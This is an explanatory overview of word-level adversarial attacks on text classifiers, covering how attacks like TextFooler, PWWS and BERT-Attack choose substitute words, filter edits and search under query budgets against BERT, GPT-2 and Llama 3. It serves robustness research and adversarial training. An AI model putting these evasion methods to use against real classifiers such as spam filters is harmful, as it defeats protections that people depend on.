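# Search strategies for word-level adversarial attacks on text models: greedy, combinatorial, annealing and embedding-space search

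## Word substitution attacks as a search problem

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" for a film review or "spam" for an email. A word-level attack replaces a few words so that the classifier's prediction changes, although a human reader would still give the text its original label. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model and the edited text an adversarial example. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it rated the phrase as negative with 100% confidence.

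One swap was enough in that example, but an attack often has to change several words at once, and even a single sentence allows too many combinations of replacements to try them all. Every attack so needs a search method, a rule that decides which edited texts to try on the victim model and in what order. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2018 and 2024, against BERT and smaller networks. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still formulates the problem in much the same way for a set of victim models that includes GPT-4o.

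### From pixels to words

Work on adversarial examples started with image classifiers, and the methods used there do not carry over directly to text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, traces this to three properties of text: it is discrete, people notice changes to it, and changes tend to alter its meaning. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can shift thousands of them by amounts too small to see, using the gradient of the model's error to choose the direction. An attacker cannot shift a word like "perfect" slightly and has to replace it with a different word. Any reader can see the replacement, and it may change the correct label along with the prediction. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) mention an attacker who changes "she" to "he" to mislead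 a gender identification model. This attack is invalid because the correct answer changes along with the prediction.

Text classifiers convert words into vectors of numbers, called embeddings, and one could run an image attack on those vectors. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) rejected this approach because it amounts to replacing every word with one that has a nearby embedding, which yields odd sentences. The distance measures used for images also fail on text. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that one of them, which counts changed elements, gives a synonym and an antonym the same distance. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) concluded that text attacks need explicit linguistic constraints instead of the requirement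 that the altered input be indistinguishable from the original. Depending on the use, these constraints cover meaning, grammar, overlap with the original characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and compute gradients. An attacker with score-based access submits a text and gets back a probability for each label, while one with label-only access gets back only the predicted label. Researchers call both score-based and label-only access "black-box", and often call the first "soft-label" and the second "hard-label".

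Many of the best-known attacks assume score-based access, including those of Alzantot and colleagues and of Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. The latter attack, TextFooler, produced the "spotless" example. Guo and colleagues object that most real-world interfaces return no confidence scores, and Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, call label-only access the most realistic setting.

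Each call to the victim model is a query. Queries cost money, and many nearly identical inputs in a row can expose the attacker, so an attacker outside the laboratory works under a query budget, which is a maximum number of queries per text. Liang and colleagues include this budget in their problem statement and set it to 100 queries for their main comparison.

### The four parts of an attack

In *TextAttack*, which introduced a software library of the same name, Morris and colleagues break every attack into four parts. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, which means making the model output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A transformation generates edits, which in a word-level attack replace a word with one from its candidate set. The candidates may come from a thesaurus, embeddings or a language model. Constraints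 reject edits that damage meaning or grammar, and a search method chooses among the remaining edits.

TextFooler fits this scheme. Its goal is to make the model predict any wrong label. It proposes up to 50 near-synonyms for each word, and its constraints require the replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and the new sentence to have a minimum similarity to the old one. Its search method takes the words in order of importance, which it estimates by deleting each word and measuring how much the probability of the correct label falls.

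The scheme matters because published attacks overlap so much. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, observe that many differ in only one component. Of the 16 attacks that the TextAttack library reimplemented in 2020, eight use the same search method as TextFooler. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, found a worse problem with comparisons between attacks, which is that papers proposing a new search method often changed the transformation or the constraints too. A higher success rate might therefore reflect better search or just looser rules about which edits were valid.

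### The score and the size of the search space

The transformation and the constraints together fix the search space: all the edited texts that the attack is allowed to use. To find its way through them under score-based access, an untargeted attack usually tries to raise a number called the score. Yoo and colleagues define it as

$$\text{score}(x') = 1 - F_y(x')$$

where $x'$ is the edited text, $y$ is the correct label of the original text, and $F_y(x')$ is the probability that the victim model assigns to $y$. With two labels, the prediction flips once the score passes 0.50. With three or more, some other label has to overtake $y$. In one example from Alzantot and colleagues, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the wrong label won with only 43%.

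The formula assumes that $y$ is still the correct label of $x'$. Changing "she" to "he" may raise the score as much as any good synonym would, and only the constraints can rule out such an edit.

The size of the search space follows from a short count. Suppose a text has $W$ replaceable words and each has $T$ candidates. Every word can stay as it is or become one of its candidates, which makes $T+1$ options per word and $(T+1)^W$ texts in all. One of those is the unedited original, so the number of edited texts is

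$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

Reviews in MR, a dataset of short film reviews that many of these papers use, average 20 words. With 8 candidate substitutes per word, a 20-word review has $9^{20} - 1$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, possible edited versions. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take roughly 385 million years.

Limiting the number of changed words shrinks the search space enormously, but it is still too large to search exhaustively. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to at most 20% of the words in a review. For the 20-word text, that limit is four words, which leaves about 20 million possible edited texts, some 200,000 times as many as an attacker could test with a budget of 100 queries.

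### A review with three replaceable words

For example, a review might have three replaceable words, A, B and C, each with one substitute. There are then $2^3 - 1 = 7$ possible edited texts, and the prediction changes when the probability of the correct label falls below 0.50.

| Words replaced | Probability of the correct label | Score | Prediction flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.05 | no |
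| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | no |
| B | 0.75 | 0.25 | no |
| C | 0.85 | 0.15 | no |
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | no |
| A, C | 0.62 | 0.38 | no |
| B, C | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes |
| A, B, C | 0.45 | 0.55 | yes |

The best attack replaces B and C and leaves A unchanged, even though A has the largest effect on its own. Replacing A alone lowers the probability by 0.25, compared with 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C. But replacing B and C together lowers it by 0.55, far more than the 0.30 sum of their separate effects, and replacing A as well raises the probability slightly. An attacker who starts with A and never reconsiders that choice must replace all three words to flip the prediction, and so fails if the rules allow only two replacements.

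An attacker who can see the model's scores learns one of the probabilities in the table from each query. If the model returns only labels, the original and five of the edited texts get the same label, so the attacker cannot tell which of those five edits are promising and which are useless.

The numbers are invented, but researchers report the same kind of interaction in real classifiers. Liang and colleagues randomly masked words in the MR phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline" while holding others fixed. The prediction was stable enough to meet their threshold when they held "great" and "character" fixed together, but not when they held only "great" fixed. They criticise attacks that score words one at a time for missing such groups. Guo and colleagues similarly criticise greedy search for settling one position at a time without revisiting earlier ones.

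### Success, cost and quality

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which an attack finds an edit that flips the prediction. Some papers instead report after-attack accuracy, the accuracy after all successful edits are applied, and it is easy to convert one to the other. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack succeeded on (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or about 87%, of the texts that BERT had classified correctly.

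Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the average number of queries per text, which was 166 in that experiment. Yoo and colleagues use this average as a stand-in for running time, but it leaves out the attacker's own computation, such as running a language model to propose candidates. It also doesn't show how well an attack would do if it were limited to 100 queries. The success rate at a fixed query budget does show this, and Yoo and colleagues plot it as well.

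The commonest measure of quality is the perturbation rate, the share of words in the text that the attack replaced. For a text of $L$ words it is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}(w_i \neq w_i')$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the word at position $i$ changed and 0 if it did not. For TextFooler against BERT on MR the average was 16.7%. Researchers add a similarity between the two texts, typically the cosine of the angle between vectors from a sentence encoder. For fluency they count grammatical errors or compute perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a language model.

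These automatic measures can't establish that the correct label survived. Only human readers can check that, and studies using them disagree. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 edited film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Zang and colleagues ran a similar test with crowd workers and three attacks on SST-2, a dataset of short review sentences. The workers' labels were right for 90.0% of the original sentences but for only 65.5% to 74.5% of the edited ones, with both the lowest and highest figures coming from the attack of Alzantot and colleagues. Length may explain part of the gap, since a long review has more unedited text that still expresses the sentiment. Without a validity check, a success rate includes some edits that changed the correct label.

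### How attacks became combinatorial optimisation, and why people run them

Alzantot and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried to flip predictions by replacing as few words as possible, but ignored meaning and syntax and got incoherent text. Alzantot and colleagues wanted an attack that made few, sensible changes and did not need gradients. They chose a genetic algorithm, which recombines the better members of a population of edited texts, because such algorithms do well on combinatorial optimisation, the task of finding the best combination among a finite but enormous number.

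Zang and colleagues use the term in their title and split the problem into two steps: reducing the search space to plausible edits, then searching it. For the search they used particle swarm optimisation, another population method. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) still uses this argument to defend a new genetic attack, on the ground that the space is vast but most existing attacks refine a single text at a time.

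People run these attacks partly for security, since spam filters and review-based recommendations depend on text classifiers, but mostly to measure robustness. An adversarial example that a reader has checked proves a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because the search may have missed an example that exists. In the three-word review with a limit of two replacements, the attacker who starts with A would report that the model withstood the attack, although replacing B and C defeats it.

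Adversarial examples also serve as training data. In adversarial training, developers add them to the training set or generate new ones during training, as *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) describes. Early results were mixed. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial examples to a training set of film reviews and found no gain in robustness on the test set. Zang and colleagues added 692 and lowered the success rate of their own attack, initially 93.8%, by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.3 points when they hand-picked valid examples.

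The library's own training loop, which replaces the training texts with adversarial versions and regenerates them periodically, improved robustness more. In the *TextAttack* experiments of Morris and colleagues, it raised a small recurrent network's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.2% to 29.6%, while accuracy on unedited text fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Such a loop attacks the whole training set repeatedly, so a search method that needs thousands of queries per text is of little use in it.

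## How candidate words are chosen and filtered

The size and quality of a search space depend on where the candidate words come from and which edits the constraints reject. Zang and colleagues compare three sources of candidates on the SST-2 sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped."

Most attacks don't replace function words such as "the" and "and", which leaves five words to replace in this sentence: "breaks", "pie", "dish", "screams" and "handicapped". For "pie", the thesaurus WordNet has no synonyms. Word vectors combined with a language model give a handful of words, including "tart", "cake" and "shoemaker". HowNet, a database that describes the meanings of words, gives more than 60, including "pizza", "ham" and "popcorn". Other attacks hide "pie" and use a masked language model to predict words that could fill the gap.

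### Neighbours among word vectors

GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Antonyms occur in much the same contexts as synonyms, so they also get similar vectors. The nearest GloVe neighbour of "east" is "west", and the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attack that took its candidates from these neighbours could reverse the meaning of a review and so change its correct label.

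Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, developed a correction that most vector-based attacks now rely on. Counter-fitting starts from existing vectors $v_i$, a list $A$ of antonym pairs and a list $S$ of synonym pairs. It then looks for new vectors $v_i'$ that minimise the sum of three penalties, where the distance $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

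$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max(0,\, 1 - d(v_u', v_w')) \;+\; \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d(v_u', v_w') \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \max(0,\, d(v_i', v_j') - d(v_i, v_j))$$

The first penalty pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, and the second pulls synonyms together. The third penalises moving a word away from $N(i)$, its close neighbours in the original space, which preserves the information the vectors had captured from text.

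With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, the procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. It raised the rank correlation between GloVe similarities and human similarity ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. The neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

Errors remain among the new neighbours after counter-fitting. They include the verb "afford", and those of "British" include "London" and "BBC". Counter-fitting's pushing and pulling terms also move each pair of words without accounting for how the two relate to the rest of the vocabulary. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes a successor method that addresses this weakness.

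A more basic problem for attacks is that each word has a single vector, whatever it means in the sentence. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". *AdvExpander* (2020) gives another example from TextFooler, in which "mechanised" replaced "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". Both replacements are close to some sense of the original word, but not the sense used in the sentence.

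Word vectors are still a source of candidate words. Singh and colleagues took replacements from GloVe for their 2026 attack, though its adversarial examples were slightly less similar to the original texts than those of the two older attacks they compared it with.

### Thesauri and sememes

WordNet groups words by meaning, so an attack can take synonyms directly from it, as the greedy attack PWWS did in 2019. Because people compiled the groups, antonyms are not a problem, but WordNet has no synonyms for many words, including most proper nouns. Words with several senses also lead to bad substitutions. In examples from Zang and colleagues, WordNet synonyms turned "full of dread" into "broad of dread" and "get their pictures taken" into "puzzle their pictures taken".

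Zang and colleagues used sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning, to find more candidates than WordNet offers without the loose associations of word vectors. HowNet describes each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes. The attack lets one word replace another if some sense of the first has exactly the same sememes as some sense of the second. It replaces only content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and the replacement must have the same part of speech. It looks up words by their dictionary form and then restores the inflection, so a plural noun stays plural.

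The method finds good substitutes such as "dearth" for "lack" and "canine" for "dog", but about 2,000 sememes cannot distinguish every meaning. Zang and colleagues count many of the substitutes for "pie" as appropriate, and swapping one food for another would hardly change a sentence's sentiment. But replacing "pie" with "popcorn" does change what the sentence describes, so it could change the correct label in a task that depends on facts, such as entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

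### Masked language models

Word vectors and thesauri propose the same candidates for a word wherever it appears, while a masked language model such as BERT also considers the rest of the sentence. The attack hides one word, and the model estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. The most likely words become the candidates. BAE (2020) does this with BERT. BERT-Attack, from the same year, also takes its candidates from BERT's predictions but leaves the original word in the sentence.

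The candidates usually read well, but they can change the meaning of the sentence. In *BESA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that "like" and "hate" fit equally well when the verb is masked in a sentence about liking a film. Similarly, masking "pie" in "pie dish" leaves a gap that "glass" or "empty" could fill as easily as the name of a food.

All these sources produce some poor substitutes. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) compares three attacks on a review containing the phrase "an enormous feeling of empathy". BAE replaced "feeling" with "need", PWWS with "smell" and TextFooler with "foreboding". The paper's own attack combines up to 50 candidates from word vectors with up to 50 from BERT, then filters them. The paper reports that using both sources gave a higher success rate and required fewer word changes than using either alone.

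### How many candidates each source provides

Zang and colleagues calculated the average number of substitutes per word on three datasets, including IMDB and SNLI. IMDB contains long film reviews, and SNLI contains sentence pairs for the entailment task.

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and language model | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet synonyms | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
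| HowNet sememes | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

Larger candidate sets gave higher success rates. The same greedy search against BERT on SST-2 succeeded on 56.2% of texts with candidates from word vectors, 64.6% with candidates from WordNet and 74.8% with candidates from sememes.

The comparison understates how many substitutes word vectors can provide. Zang and colleagues took their word-vector setup from Alzantot and colleagues, who find a word's eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours and keep the four that are most likely in context according to a language model. The average number of substitutes per word could therefore never exceed four. By contrast, TextFooler draws its candidates from up to 50 neighbours.

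Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, varied the maximum number of candidates from 10 to 80 for every source and got a different ranking. Counter-fitted vectors and masked language models produced more successful attacks than WordNet or HowNet. Raising the maximum made little difference for the two databases, probably because they soon run out of words. The limit of four candidates therefore probably explains much of the advantage that sememes had in the earlier experiment.

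More candidates also require more queries. In attacks on BERT using AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, raising the maximum number of candidates from 10 to 50 increased queries by 121% but the success rate by only 19%.

### Filters as yes-or-no tests

Morris and colleagues treat each constraint as a function that takes the original and edited texts and returns true or false. The original text $x$ consists of the words $w_1, \dots, w_L$, and the edited text $x'$ consists of the words $w_1', \dots, w_L'$. The vector of a word $w$ is $e(w)$, and $E(x)$ is the vector that a sentence encoder gives to the whole text $x$. The common filters are as follows.

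| Filter | The edited text passes if |
|---|---|
| Word similarity | $\cos(e(w_i), e(w_i')) \geq \delta$ at every changed position |
| Sentence similarity | $\cos(E(x), E(x')) \geq \epsilon$ |
| Part of speech | $w_i$ and $w_i'$ have the same part of speech at every changed position |
| Stop words | no changed $w_i$ is on a fixed list of function words |
| Number of changes | the perturbation rate is at most $\rho$ |

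If $S_i$ is the set of words that the source proposes for position $i$, and $C_1, \dots, C_m$ are the filters that an attack uses, its search space is

$$\{x' \neq x : w_i' \in \{w_i\} \cup S_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } C_1(x,x'), \dots, C_m(x,x') \text{ are all true}\}$$

In the pie sentence, the stop-word filter prevents changes to eight of the 13 words. Zang and colleagues limit changes to 25% of the words, which would allow an attack to replace at most three of the other five. There would be 375 possible edited texts if each of the five words had three candidates, and 14,575 if each had 11, which is close to the sememe average on SST-2.

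An attack can check word similarity, part of speech and stop words separately for each position before the search begins. Sentence similarity and the number of changed words depend on all the swaps together. Two swaps may each pass alone but fail together, so an attack has to repeat these two checks during the search. The checks need no queries to the victim model, although running a sentence encoder on every candidate takes computing time.

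The usual encoder is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a neural network that turns a text into a vector of fixed length. In TextFooler, it filters out bad substitutions that word vectors alone would allow. Without the sentence filter, the attack replaced "expressive" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive" with the noun "diction". With the filter, it chose "affective", which is an imperfect substitute but is also an adjective.

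USE measures similarity of meaning only roughly. On a standard test of sentence similarity, its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.782, compared with 0.865 for a version of BERT fine-tuned for this task. Jin and colleagues add that it is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts under about 20 words, which include most sentences in the entailment datasets. Zhan and colleagues also tested an alternative, BERTScore, which matches each word's context-dependent BERT vector with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities.

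The filter's effect also depends on which two texts it compares. Jin and colleagues describe TextFooler as comparing the edited text with the original, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the partly edited text from the previous step. With this step-by-step comparison, every swap can pass the filter even if the final text is very different from the original.

The part-of-speech filter relies on a tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Many English words can be more than one part of speech, so an ungrammatical substitute can pass the filter. For example, TextFooler replaced "biking", which can be a noun or a verb, with "motorcycle", producing "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Some attacks therefore add a grammar checker.

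None of these filters checks whether a replacement changes the correct label. In the entailment task, replacing "kid" with its close neighbour "girl" can change the label, because a sentence about a running kid entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". Even a perfect synonym can change the label on some tasks. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

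### The search spaces of six attacks

The next table lists the sources of candidate words and the filters used in six well-known attacks. The genetic attack is by Alzantot and colleagues, and the sememe attack is by Zang and colleagues. The settings for PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, and TextFooler's USE threshold, come from Zhan and colleagues' list.

| Attack | Source and maximum candidates per word | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Same part of speech | Stop words excluded | Limit on changes |
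|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors, 50 | cosine 0.7 (0.5 in later papers) | USE 0.5 | yes | yes | none |
| PWWS | WordNet, all synonyms | none | none | no | yes | none listed |
| Genetic attack | counter-fitted vectors, 8, of which a language model keeps 4 | Euclidean distance at most 0.5 | none | no | articles and prepositions | 20% (reviews), 25% (entailment) |
| Sememe attack | HowNet, all matches | none | none | yes | replaces content words only | 25% |
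| BERT-Attack | BERT, 48 | none | USE 0.2 | no | yes | none listed |
| BAE | BERT, 50 | none | USE 0.8 | yes | yes | none listed |

BERT-Attack and BAE take nearly the same number of candidate words from the same model, but BERT-Attack's threshold for sentence similarity is 0.2 and BAE's is 0.8. BERT-Attack can therefore use many edits that BAE must reject, so their published success rates are not directly comparable.

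Reported settings differ even for a single attack. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, while both Morris and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues give 0.5. The lower threshold admits candidates that the original description rules out.

Papers report three different thresholds for the genetic attack. Alzantot and colleagues set a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5, Morris and colleagues report a minimum cosine of 0.75, and Zhan and colleagues list a minimum similarity of 0.5. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, and a squared distance of 0.5 to a cosine of 0.75. Morris and colleagues' figure would make sense if the original software measured squared distances. A cosine threshold of 0.5 would be far looser than either.

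## Greedy search by word importance

The commonest way to search the space of edited texts is greedy. The attack ranks the words once by importance, works down the list and never reconsiders a replacement. TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack all follow roughly these steps:

1. Query the original text to get the probability of the correct label.
2. Give each word an importance score and sort the words from most to least important.
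3. Take the next word on the list and query the text with each of its candidates in turn.
4. Stop if a candidate flips the prediction. Otherwise keep the candidate that raises the score most, and return to step 3.
5. If the list runs out before the prediction flips, the attack has failed.

TextFooler leaves a word unchanged if no candidate replacement raises the score. If several candidates for a word flip the prediction, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, so it queries all of that word's candidates even after one has succeeded. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) stops at the first candidate that flips the prediction. It also visits only a fixed share of the words, starting with the most important.

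BERT-Attack gets the candidates for every position from a single pass of BERT over the original text. This is fast, but the candidates don't reflect swaps already made. Rare words take more work because BERT splits them into pieces. With 48 candidates per piece, a word in two pieces has 2,304 possible replacements, which BERT ranks by perplexity. Ranking them takes computing time but no queries to the target model.

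### Ranking rules

TextFooler ranks words by deletion. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

If deleting the word flips the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score. With two labels, this rise equals the fall in the original label's probability, so the score doubles.

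BERT-Attack replaces the word with a mask token instead of deleting it, and compares the model's logits for the correct label.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS. A word's saliency is the fall in probability when an "unknown word" token replaces it, and its gain is the largest fall that any of its synonyms produces. PWWS ranks words by gain multiplied by a weight that rises with saliency. A word that strongly affects the classifier but has no useful synonym therefore ranks lower, whereas TextFooler would try to replace it early and waste queries on it.

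An attacker with white-box access can measure a word's importance by the norm of the gradient of the model's error with respect to the word's embedding. The norm is larger when the prediction is more sensitive to the word, and one backward pass gives it for every word. Jin and colleagues call selecting important words trivial in this setting.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* that deleting or masking a word damages the sentence, so the attacker cannot tell whether the probability fell because the word was important or because the input had become strange.

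Even so, ranking helps a lot, although two experiments differ widely on how much. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler visit words in random order while replacing the same share of them, its success rate against BERT on MR fell from 87% to 21%. Maheshwary and colleagues also tried random order, against BERT on IMDB, but let the share of replaced words grow. The attack still succeeded on 90.5% of reviews, compared with 96.4% for their own ranking, but it replaced 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%. On a long review, then, an attack in random order usually succeeds, and ranking mainly reduces the number of words it replaces.

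### The three-word review again

Suppose the three replaceable words in the invented review rank A, B, C in importance when each is deleted in turn. The attack replaces A first, which lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.70. Replacing B lowers it to 0.60, and replacing C lowers it to 0.45, which flips the prediction.

The attack has changed three words, although changing only B and C would have been enough. PWWS would probably start with A too, since A also has the largest gain. An attack that rescans the remaining words after every swap would still choose B and then C after swapping A.

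Greedy search needs almost as many queries as exhaustive search here. It uses one query for the original text, three for the ranking and three for the swaps, for a total of seven, while exhaustive search uses eight.

### What greedy search costs

The advantage appears in longer texts. With $W$ replaceable words and $T$ candidates for each, ranking by deletion takes $W$ queries and trying every candidate takes at most $W \cdot T$, so the total, leaving out the query for the original text, is at most

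$$W + W \cdot T$$

For $W = 20$ words with $T = 8$ candidates each, the search takes up to 180 queries, a tiny fraction of the search space. If the prediction flips at the $k$-th word on the list, the search takes only $W + k \cdot T$ queries, or 52 when $k$ is four.

PWWS can't save queries by stopping early in this way, because it has to find the best synonym for every word before it can rank the words. It therefore uses the full $W + W \cdot T$ queries in advance, then one more per swap. Measurements in *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fit this account. On MR, PWWS used about 285 queries per text whether the victim model was a convolutional network, a recurrent network or BERT. TextFooler used 98, 99 and 145 respectively, with more for BERT because fooling it took more swaps.

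The number of queries TextFooler makes grows almost in proportion to text length. Jin and colleagues measured 166 queries against BERT for reviews averaging 20 words, 1,134 for IMDB reviews averaging 215 words and 4,403 for news articles averaging 885. TextFooler spends most of these queries comparing candidate replacements. Ranking takes one query per word, which is 12% of the queries on the shortest texts and about 20% on the longest.

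BERT-Attack needed just 454 queries on IMDB and reduced accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. Nearly half of those queries went to ranking words by importance. Stopping at the first successful candidate saves queries, but BERT-Attack also has looser filters than TextFooler, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its search.

TextFooler's pseudocode wastes some ranking queries by scoring every word before removing the stop words. The pie sentence from the previous section takes 13 queries to rank, eight of them for words that the attack will never replace. Ranking is a more serious problem under a strict query budget. With 100 queries per text, an attacker would run out less than halfway through ranking an average IMDB review, before trying any substitutes.

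### Querying one candidate from each group

Maheshwary and colleagues wanted a word ranking that accounts for the available substitutes, as PWWS does, but without querying all of them. Their method gives each word two scores and multiplies them.

The first score comes from an attention model, a separate classifier that assigns a weight to each word. It weights the whole text in one pass, without querying the victim model. To attack a model trained on IMDB, the researchers trained the attention model on Yelp, a dataset of business reviews, and vice versa.

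The second score estimates a word's gain. The attack puts each candidate into the sentence, converts the results into vectors with USE, the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses as a filter, and groups similar vectors by locality-sensitive hashing. This technique draws a random vector $r$ and gives each sentence vector $u$ the bit 1 if $r \cdot u \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise. Five random vectors give a five-bit code, and sentences with the same code form a group. If the angle between two sentence vectors is $\theta$, they fall into the same group with probability

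$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^5$$

which is 59% for an angle of 18 degrees. The attack repeats the hashing 15 times and uses the round with the fewest groups. It then queries one random sentence from each group and takes the largest fall in probability as the word's second score.

The method assumes that sentences with similar vectors affect the victim model similarly, and that words that matter to one review classifier also matter to another. Choosing the round with the fewest groups uses the fewest queries, but that round is the most likely to group dissimilar sentences. After ranking the words, the attack queries the victim model with every candidate replacement for each word it visits, as TextFooler does.

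Against BERT on IMDB, with the same search space for both attacks, PWWS used 1,584 queries and succeeded on 97.5% of reviews. The new ranking used 563 queries and succeeded on 96.4%, but it replaced 7.5% of the words, compared with 5.2% for PWWS. With a limit of 1,000 queries, it succeeded on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best older attack.

The contribution of each score is less clear. Ranking by attention alone took 851 queries and ranking by hashing alone took 695, while random order took only 508. It is strange that attention took more queries than random order, because neither requires any queries for ranking and the attack replaced fewer words when it used attention. Maheshwary and colleagues don't explain the difference.

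### Learning from earlier attacks

BufferSearch ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, but uses fewer queries to test candidate replacements. For each text it attacks, it records how much each swap lowered the probability of the correct label. When a word appears again in a text with the same label, it uses these records to drop candidates that worked poorly before.

The procedure sorts a word's candidates by their average past effect and picks the one 30% of the way down as a benchmark, or pivot. It keeps another candidate $c$ only if a statistical test suggests that $c$ has a larger effect than the pivot $p$. The test statistic, from Welch's t-test, is

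$$t = \frac{\bar{h}_c - \bar{h}_p}{\sqrt{s_c^2/n_c + s_p^2/n_p}}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average past effect, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of past trials. The significance level of 0.3 is lenient, so the evidence for keeping a candidate need not be strong. The first time a word appears, there are no records and the attack queries all its candidates.

BufferSearch assumes a swap that worked in one text will work in another, whatever the surrounding words. It also needs a stream of texts to attack, though not necessarily a very long one. When Lv and colleagues increased the number of earlier texts from 1,000 to 10,000, the results improved only slightly.

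Assuming that ranking takes one query per word, the pruning cut candidate queries against BERT by between 40% and 47%, less than the 70% expected from keeping at most 30% of the candidates. Words without any records probably account for part of the shortfall.

### Searching by segment

Other methods use fewer queries to rank the words. BinarySelect, from 2025, removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the probability more, and repeats the process on that half until one word is left. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) generalises this to $N$ segments at each step. With three segments, selecting the first word in a 215-word review takes about 15 queries, compared with 215 for deleting each word in turn.

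The saving shrinks as the attack replaces more words, because each new word requires another search through the segments, while a deletion ranking covers every word from the start. Belde and colleagues tested this on IMDB against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Most words replaced | Deletion ranking | Three segments |
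|---|---|---|
| 3 | 215 (18%) | 35 (12%) |
| 5 | 216 (27%) | 45 (19%) |
| 15 | 250 (56%) | 83 (41%) |
| no limit | 425 (99%) | 461 (98%) |

Splitting needs far fewer model queries when the attack may replace only a few words, but it picks worse words. It assumes that the most influential word is in the most influential segment, which can fail when a segment contains opposing words. If a sentence praises the acting and condemns the plot, removing the whole sentence may barely change the prediction, even though some of its words matter a lot.

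Hybrid Select combines BinarySelect with deletion ranking. It splits the text until a segment is shorter than 10% of the original, then deletes the words in that segment one by one. A sentence-level version starts by removing whole sentences. Belde and colleagues report up to 25.82% fewer queries, but their example, a fall from 484 to 362 queries against DistilBERT on IMDB, uses BinarySelect as the baseline. Ordinary greedy search with deletion ranking took 425 queries, so Hybrid Select used 15% fewer, with a success rate of 98% compared with 99% for deletion ranking.

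Results for larger victim models vary. Against GPT-2 on IMDB, a sentence-level version cut queries from 593 to 428 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. Against Llama 3, the word-level version with three segments needed almost as many queries (427 compared with 430) but raised the success rate from 98% to 100%.

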